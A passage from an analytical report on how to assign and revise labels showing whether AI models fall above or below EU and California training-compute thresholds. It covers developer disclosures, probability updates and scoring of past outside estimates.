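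The EU is already close to this arrangement. Providers must keep a compute figure on file unless their models fall under the open-source exemption, and the Commission can demand the figure and fine providers who should have notified it but didn't. The guidelines still lack a rule on how much outside suspicion justifies a request. California would need to add more, starting with a duty for developers of models near 10^26 operations to record their training compute and give the figure to the state on request.

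## When should a label change, and what does a new disclosure settle?

A label can change because an estimator learns something about the model, corrects a method, or finds that the developer has trained the model further. It can also change because someone redefines training compute or moves the threshold. Only some of these changes mean the old label was a mistake. It can be hard to decide whether a new disclosure should change a label. On 4 December 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but did not say which ones.

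### Why labels change

| Cause | Was the old label wrong? | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| New facts about the model | Only if it put the model on the wrong side | Both estimates, with their dates and sources |
| Corrected method | Possibly, along with others that used the method | Both methods, and a list of the models affected |
| Further training | No, it was right for the earlier version | An entry for each version, with the running total |
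| Changed definition | No, it described a different total | The total under each definition |
| Moved threshold | No | The same estimate, with a label for each threshold and the dates it applied |

An "unresolved" label describes the evidence available at the time, so new facts can't show that it put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. If OpenAI published GPT-4's training compute tomorrow, an "unresolved" label for that model would be out of date whichever side the figure fell on. A "confidently above" label would be wrong if the model turned out to be below the threshold, but even a careful estimator using a 95% cut-off will sometimes make this mistake.

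When an estimator corrects a method, other models usually need checking too. Someone who discovers that they used total instead of active parameters for one mixture-of-experts model has probably done the same for others. Any labels that relied on this mistake were unjustified from the start.

Further training is easy to miss because a developer may keep the model's name. If a company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and later adds 15%, the total rises to about 1.04×10^25 FLOP and the model crosses the EU threshold. The label "below" was correct until then. The EU therefore expects providers to keep monitoring the total after release.

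A change of definition could affect many models at once. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* criticizes adding pre-training and post-training compute together, because an operation used in reasoning training can improve a model far more than one used in pre-training. Epoch estimates that reasoning training for the strongest version of o1 took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. If lawmakers responded by setting separate thresholds for the two stages, every model would need two estimates, and a record of only the total would not be enough to classify it.

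If better evidence and a new rule arrive at the same time, the estimator should apply them one at a time and record the result after each. Otherwise a reader can't tell which one changed the model's class.

### Three revisions in Epoch AI's records

The estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 have both changed since Epoch's mid-2025 survey. The table uses an error factor of 3 for the first Grok-3 entry, which Epoch called high-precision, and 10 for all the others.

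| Model and date | Best estimate (FLOP) | Chance above 10^25 | Chance above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, mid-2025 | 6.4×10^25 | 91% | 37% |
| GPT-4.5, 2026 | 3.8×10^26 | over 99% | 83% |
| Grok-3, mid-2025 | 4.6×10^26 | over 99% | 99% |
| Grok-3, 2026 | 3.5×10^26 | 99% | 81% |

When GPT-4.5's training compute estimate rose sixfold, its label at the EU threshold changed from unresolved to confidently above. Its label at the US threshold stayed unresolved, although its probability of being above that threshold more than doubled. Neither old label was wrong. Epoch probably replaced an estimate based on test scores with one based on more direct evidence, which would count as a change of method for this model.

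Grok-3's label at 10^26 changed the other way, from confidently above to unresolved, because Epoch now considers its estimate less accurate. The drop in the best estimate would not have changed the label on its own, since an estimate of 3.5×10^26 with an error factor of 3 still gives a 97% chance of being above the threshold. A record of only the two best estimates would not show why the label changed.

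Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth when Epoch listed it, so the compute figure was a forecast of the finished total. A record for an unfinished model should give the compute used so far, if anyone can estimate it, separately from the expected total. The label should be "expected to be above" until the run has passed the threshold.

Epoch has also removed some estimates, including its figure of 1.5×10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4. The resulting blank cell looks the same as one that was never filled in. Labeling the cell "Estimate withdrawn", with the date and the old figure, would let readers find other estimates that depended on it.

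### Anthropic's disclosure

The disclosure was part of an argument about how to slow AI development. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures for the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. Pachocki suggested that companies use it to set common limits, and pass each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave Anthropic's loss figures and described the drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

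Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that many took "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. He later clarified that the figures include post-training, according to backslashN.

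McCandlish acknowledged that publishing these figures would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need large amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

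Anthropic's figures include post-training, which brings them close to the total that California's SB 53 counts. If they leave out the compute used to generate private synthetic data, the total under the European Commission's guidelines would be higher. An estimator comparing them with the EU threshold should allow for this.

Anthropic's statement is much better evidence than an outside estimate for the models the statement covers, because Anthropic has the training logs. Epoch AI had last updated its model database on 24 November, according to its *AI scaling*, so the estimates there predate the disclosure.

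The loss figures also help classify older models. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, which supports Epoch's view that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o or something very like it. In the lineage argument described earlier, raising the chance that o1's parent used at least as much compute as GPT-4o from 90% to 99% would raise o1's chance of being above 10^25 FLOP from about 82% to about 90%, which would still leave its classification unresolved.

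GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index (137 versus 149). A large pre-training run followed by less reinforcement learning would produce this pattern. That explanation fits Epoch's higher estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute and would explain why estimates based on test scores were lower.

### Which earlier estimates does it contradict?

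Anthropic's statement weakens one assumption behind Epoch's old compute estimate for Claude Opus 4, namely that a later and larger Claude model would have taken more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It does not directly contradict the estimate, because it covers models released in 2026 and Opus 4 came out in May 2025. If Anthropic was already improving its efficiency quickly in 2025, Opus 4 could have taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a possibility that Epoch's range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 allowed for.

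Outside guesses about the 2026 models were often higher. In backslashN's discussion, Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor who estimates the size of AI models, had to revise a guess about the Claude Opus 4 series. The old guess was 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens. The new one is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion. The usual formula gives:

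- **Old guess:** 6 × (6.5×10^11) × (7.8×10^13) ≈ 3.0×10^26 FLOP
- **New guess:** 6 × (4.5×10^11) × (2.7×10^13) ≈ 7.3×10^25 FLOP

Nesov made the fourfold cut partly by assuming that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and partly by halving the assumed chip capacity from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. Nesov chose the new inputs to fit the disclosure and the likely profit margins on selling access to the model, so their agreement with the disclosure isn't evidence that they are right.

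Nesov also pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov thinks the models below the line probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5. (Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, so the statement does not strictly cover it.)

Estimates of Mythos's size make this plausible. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, guessed that Mythos had about 10 trillion parameters, perhaps 800 billion of them active. At 60 tokens per active parameter, training it would take about 2.3×10^26 FLOP. Training would take less than 10^26 FLOP only if Anthropic had used fewer than about 21 trillion tokens, or 26 per active parameter. That ratio is low, though Meta used fewer than 40 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B. To reach 10^27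 FLOP, a model of this size would need about 208 trillion tokens.

Continued training makes the totals harder to interpret. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI keep training existing models and release the results under new names, and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If so, the total for Fable 5.2 should include the compute used to train Fable 5. A figure for the latest stage alone could be under 10^26 even if the total was over it.

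Another reader, backslashN, called the news really bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might now be able to train a frontier model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and improvements since then made training three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

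### What "most" settles

A statement about a group of models changes each member's probability of being above the threshold, even if it names none of them. With an error factor of 31, Epoch's old estimate for Claude Opus 4 implied about a 58% chance that the model was above 10^26 FLOP. Suppose an estimator had given each of ten later models a 60% chance, then learned that most of them, meaning at least six, were below. At most four could then be above.

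If the errors are independent, the probability that exactly k of the ten are above is:

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10−k)

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from ten. The probabilities for k = 0 to 4 add up to 0.166, so the estimator would have given the statement only about a one-in-six chance of being true. The expected number above, now that it is known to be true, is:

[1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4)] / 0.166 ≈ 3.6

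Each model's chance of being above the threshold therefore falls from 60% to about 36%. All ten models remain unresolved, even though the statement has established that at least six are below. A database should record that fact for the group ("at most 4 of these 10 are above 10^26 FLOP"), because no set of individual labels can express it.

This calculation makes two assumptions that are probably false. The first is that the errors are independent. Outsiders estimate Anthropic's models using similar guesses about its chips and efficiency, so if they overestimated six models, they probably overestimated the rest. The second is that all ten models are equally likely to be above the line, but a year's releases include both small models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, and very large ones.

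| Assumption | Chance of being above before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, independent errors | 60% | 36% |
| Equal chances, half of each error's variance shared | 60% | 22% |
| Equal chances, whole error shared | 60% | 0% |
| Four large models and six smaller ones, independent errors | 90% and 40% | 75% and 13% |
| The same, with at least two of the large models known to be below | 90% and 40% | 47% and 26% |

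Shared errors make the statement more informative. If the models share the whole error, learning that six are below the threshold means the other four are too. But "most" normally suggests that at least one model is an exception, which doesn't fit this extreme case. Assuming an exception raises the figure for half-shared errors from 22% to 26% and hardly changes the figure for independent errors.

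The large models' chance of being above the threshold falls less when the models differ in size. In the fourth row, most of the reduction falls on the six smaller models, which were already more likely to be below the threshold. The large models' chance falls only to 75%, close to Nesov's view of Mythos and Fable.

The last row shows the effect of Anthropic's remark that the models under 10^26 include some that pushed the frontier. If the frontier models are the four large ones, at least two of them must be below 10^26, and the chance that any given one is above it falls to about even. But an Opus model could also have been the most capable available when it came out, in which case outsiders would learn less about Mythos and Fable from the remark. For the largest models here, what counts as pushing the frontier matters more than the meaning of "most".

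Learning that a model is below one threshold can also weaken its label at a lower one. For example, a model with a best estimate of 10^26 FLOP and an error factor of 10 has a 95% chance of being above the EU threshold of 10^25. If its developer then says that training took less than 10^26, this rules out the upper half of the probability distribution, all of which was above 10^25. The chance of being above 10^25 falls to 90%, and the label changes from confidently above to unresolved. If the developer instead says that it took less than 5×10^25, the chance falls to 84%. The evidence at the time justified the old label, and the model may well still be above 10^25.

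### Scoring past labels

When a developer publishes its compute, anyone can check the labels that outsiders gave the model. The comparison is fair only if the label came before the disclosure, and if the outsiders' estimate and the developer's figure use the same definition of compute and describe the same version of the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't meet the first condition at the 10^26 FLOP threshold, because Anthropic's comment that it was not a 10^26 model was already public when Epoch published its mid-2025 survey. Epoch could therefore have taken the comment into account.

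Counting right and wrong labels ignores the unresolved models, but an estimator who published probabilities can score those too. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the model was above the threshold and 0 if it was below. Lower scores are better. GPT-4's estimated chance of being above 10^25 FLOP is 90%, which would score 0.01 if the model turned out to be above and 0.81 if it was below. An estimate of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

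Estimates can also be scored against statements about a group of models. If an estimator had given each of ten models a 60% chance of being above the threshold before Anthropic's announcement, the chance that "most are below" would have been 17% with independent errors and 33% with half of the variance shared. The announcement is therefore about twice as likely under shared errors, which is modest evidence that the errors are shared.

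Errors in the best estimates show whether a method is biased. The right measure is the logarithm of the estimate divided by the true figure, so that an estimate of twice the true figure and an estimate of half of it cancel out. In Epoch's seven tests of benchmark imputation, the estimates were too high by a factor of about 1.4 on average. But with so few tests, the method's true bias could plausibly be anything from 1.3 times too low to 2.6 times too high. The uncertainty is even greater because three of the estimates came from the same test.

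A run of errors in one direction should move the remaining intervals and need not make them wider. To calculate how far, the estimator has to judge how much of the error is shared. If the estimates have been wrong by a factor of F on average in n earlier cases, and half of each error's variance is shared, the correction on the logarithmic scale is:

log10(correction) = log10(F) × n / (n + 1)

With one earlier case, the estimator corrects for half of the observed error on the log scale, and as cases accumulate the correction approaches the whole error. Suppose a developer discloses figures for four models, and outside estimates with an error factor of 10 were three times too high on average. The correction is 4/5 of log10(3), or a factor of about 2.4.

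The estimate for a fifth model from the same developer, made by the same method, should therefore drop from 2×10^26 FLOP to about 8.3×10^25. Its interval should also narrow, to an error factor of about 6, because the four disclosures have removed most of the uncertainty about the shared error. The chance that the model is above 10^26 falls from 69% to 43%. If the four errors had been large but in different directions, the best estimate would have stayed the same and the interval should have widened.

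The correction should apply only to models that share the source of the error. Errors in estimates based on Anthropic's chip prices are weak evidence about the compute of a ByteDance model whose figure came from an investors' website.

Developers also choose what to disclose. McCandlish had a reason to speak because outsiders had overestimated Claude's compute, but a company might never comment if outside estimates of its compute were about right. A record built from voluntary corrections will therefore make outside estimates look less accurate than they are. An estimator can reduce this bias by giving more weight to disclosures made for other reasons, such as when a developer publishes a model's parameters and data with its release.

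### Preventing labels from flipping back and forth

Small updates can repeatedly switch the label of a model that is as close to a cut-off as Grok-2 is at 10^25 FLOP. A publisher can avoid this by using one cut-off to give a label and a weaker one to withdraw it. For example, a model could become "confidently above" when its probability reaches 95% and keep the label until the probability falls below 90%. With an error factor of 3, the model would gain the label at a best estimate of 3.0×10^25 FLOP and lose it below about 2.35×10^25. With a factor of 10, it would gain the label at 10^26 and lose it below about 6×10^25.

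We can calculate how much stability this adds. If many models each have a 95% chance of being above the threshold when they get the label, 5% of them are really below it. If the estimator's probabilities are well calibrated, 10% of the models whose probability later falls to 90% are really below the threshold. At most half of the models can therefore ever fall to 90%, because if more than half did, more than 5% of all the models would be below the threshold.

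| Withdraw the label when the probability falls to | Most models that can ever lose the label | Greatest chance that a label still in use is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |

The last column shows the drawback of a lower withdrawal level. A publisher who withdraws the label only when the probability falls to 80% will sometimes describe a model as "confidently above" when it has a one-in-five chance of being below the threshold. Two models with identical evidence can also have different labels because one of them used to have a higher estimate. A withdrawal level of 90% is a reasonable compromise for a public list if the current probability appears beside the label. The same rule works in reverse for "confidently below", which a publisher gives when the probability of being above the threshold falls to 5% and withdraws when it rises to 10%.

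The delay should apply only to small changes in the evidence. When a developer publishes an exact count, or an estimator finds an arithmetic mistake, the label should change immediately. If the definition or threshold changes, estimators should redo the calculation with the ordinary cut-offs, because the old label referred to the previous definition or threshold.

### Proposals to move the thresholds

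The two thresholds face pressure in opposite directions. In the EU, the concern is that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover more models than regulators can assess thoroughly. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend the threshold, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so.

In the United States, Anthropic wants a lower threshold. IT之家 reports that it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient and more of its models would come under the rules. This is a guess, since Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures, but it is still a reason to take the proposal seriously, because companies seldom ask for rules that would burden them more than their rivals.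 Anthropic also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research.

McCandlish argued that the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. That would support the previous section's explanation that OpenAI was exempt because of its training compute. But McCandlish has no inside knowledge of that compute, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), like other accounts, points instead to the law's high bar for reportable incidents.

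On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for independent safety testing, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdowns and possible limits on AI systems that design their own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The main proposals it lists do not include a new compute threshold. The state's yearly review of the definition of a frontier model, which starts in 2027, would be an obvious time to consider one.

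The next table shows how moving either threshold would change the labels. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, its labels would change from those in the third column to those in the fourth, and California's would change from the fourth to the third if it lowered its threshold to 10^25.

| Model | Best estimate (error factor) | At 10^25 FLOP | At 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7×10^24 (10) | Unresolved (49%) | Confidently below (just under 5%) |
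| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 (2.3) | Unresolved (90%) | Confidently below (under 1%) |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10^25 (31) | Unresolved (82%) | Unresolved (42%) |
| Grok-3 | 3.5×10^26 (10) | Confidently above (99%) | Unresolved (81%) |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8×10^26 (10) | Confidently above (over 99%) | Unresolved (83%) |
| Grok 4 | 5.0×10^26 (31) | Confidently above (97%) | Unresolved (78%) |

Raising the EU threshold would settle the labels of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but make those of Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 unresolved. Lowering California's would do the reverse. GPT-5 would be unresolved in either case because its interval is wide. Neither proposal would reduce the number of unresolved models much, because that number depends mostly on how many estimates lie near the threshold and how rough they are.

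If California lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, Anthropic's disclosure would be much less useful for classifying the 2026 Claude models. It establishes that they were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but not whether they were below 10^25. Anthropic would know which of its models the new rule covered, but outsiders would need a second disclosure about the lower threshold.
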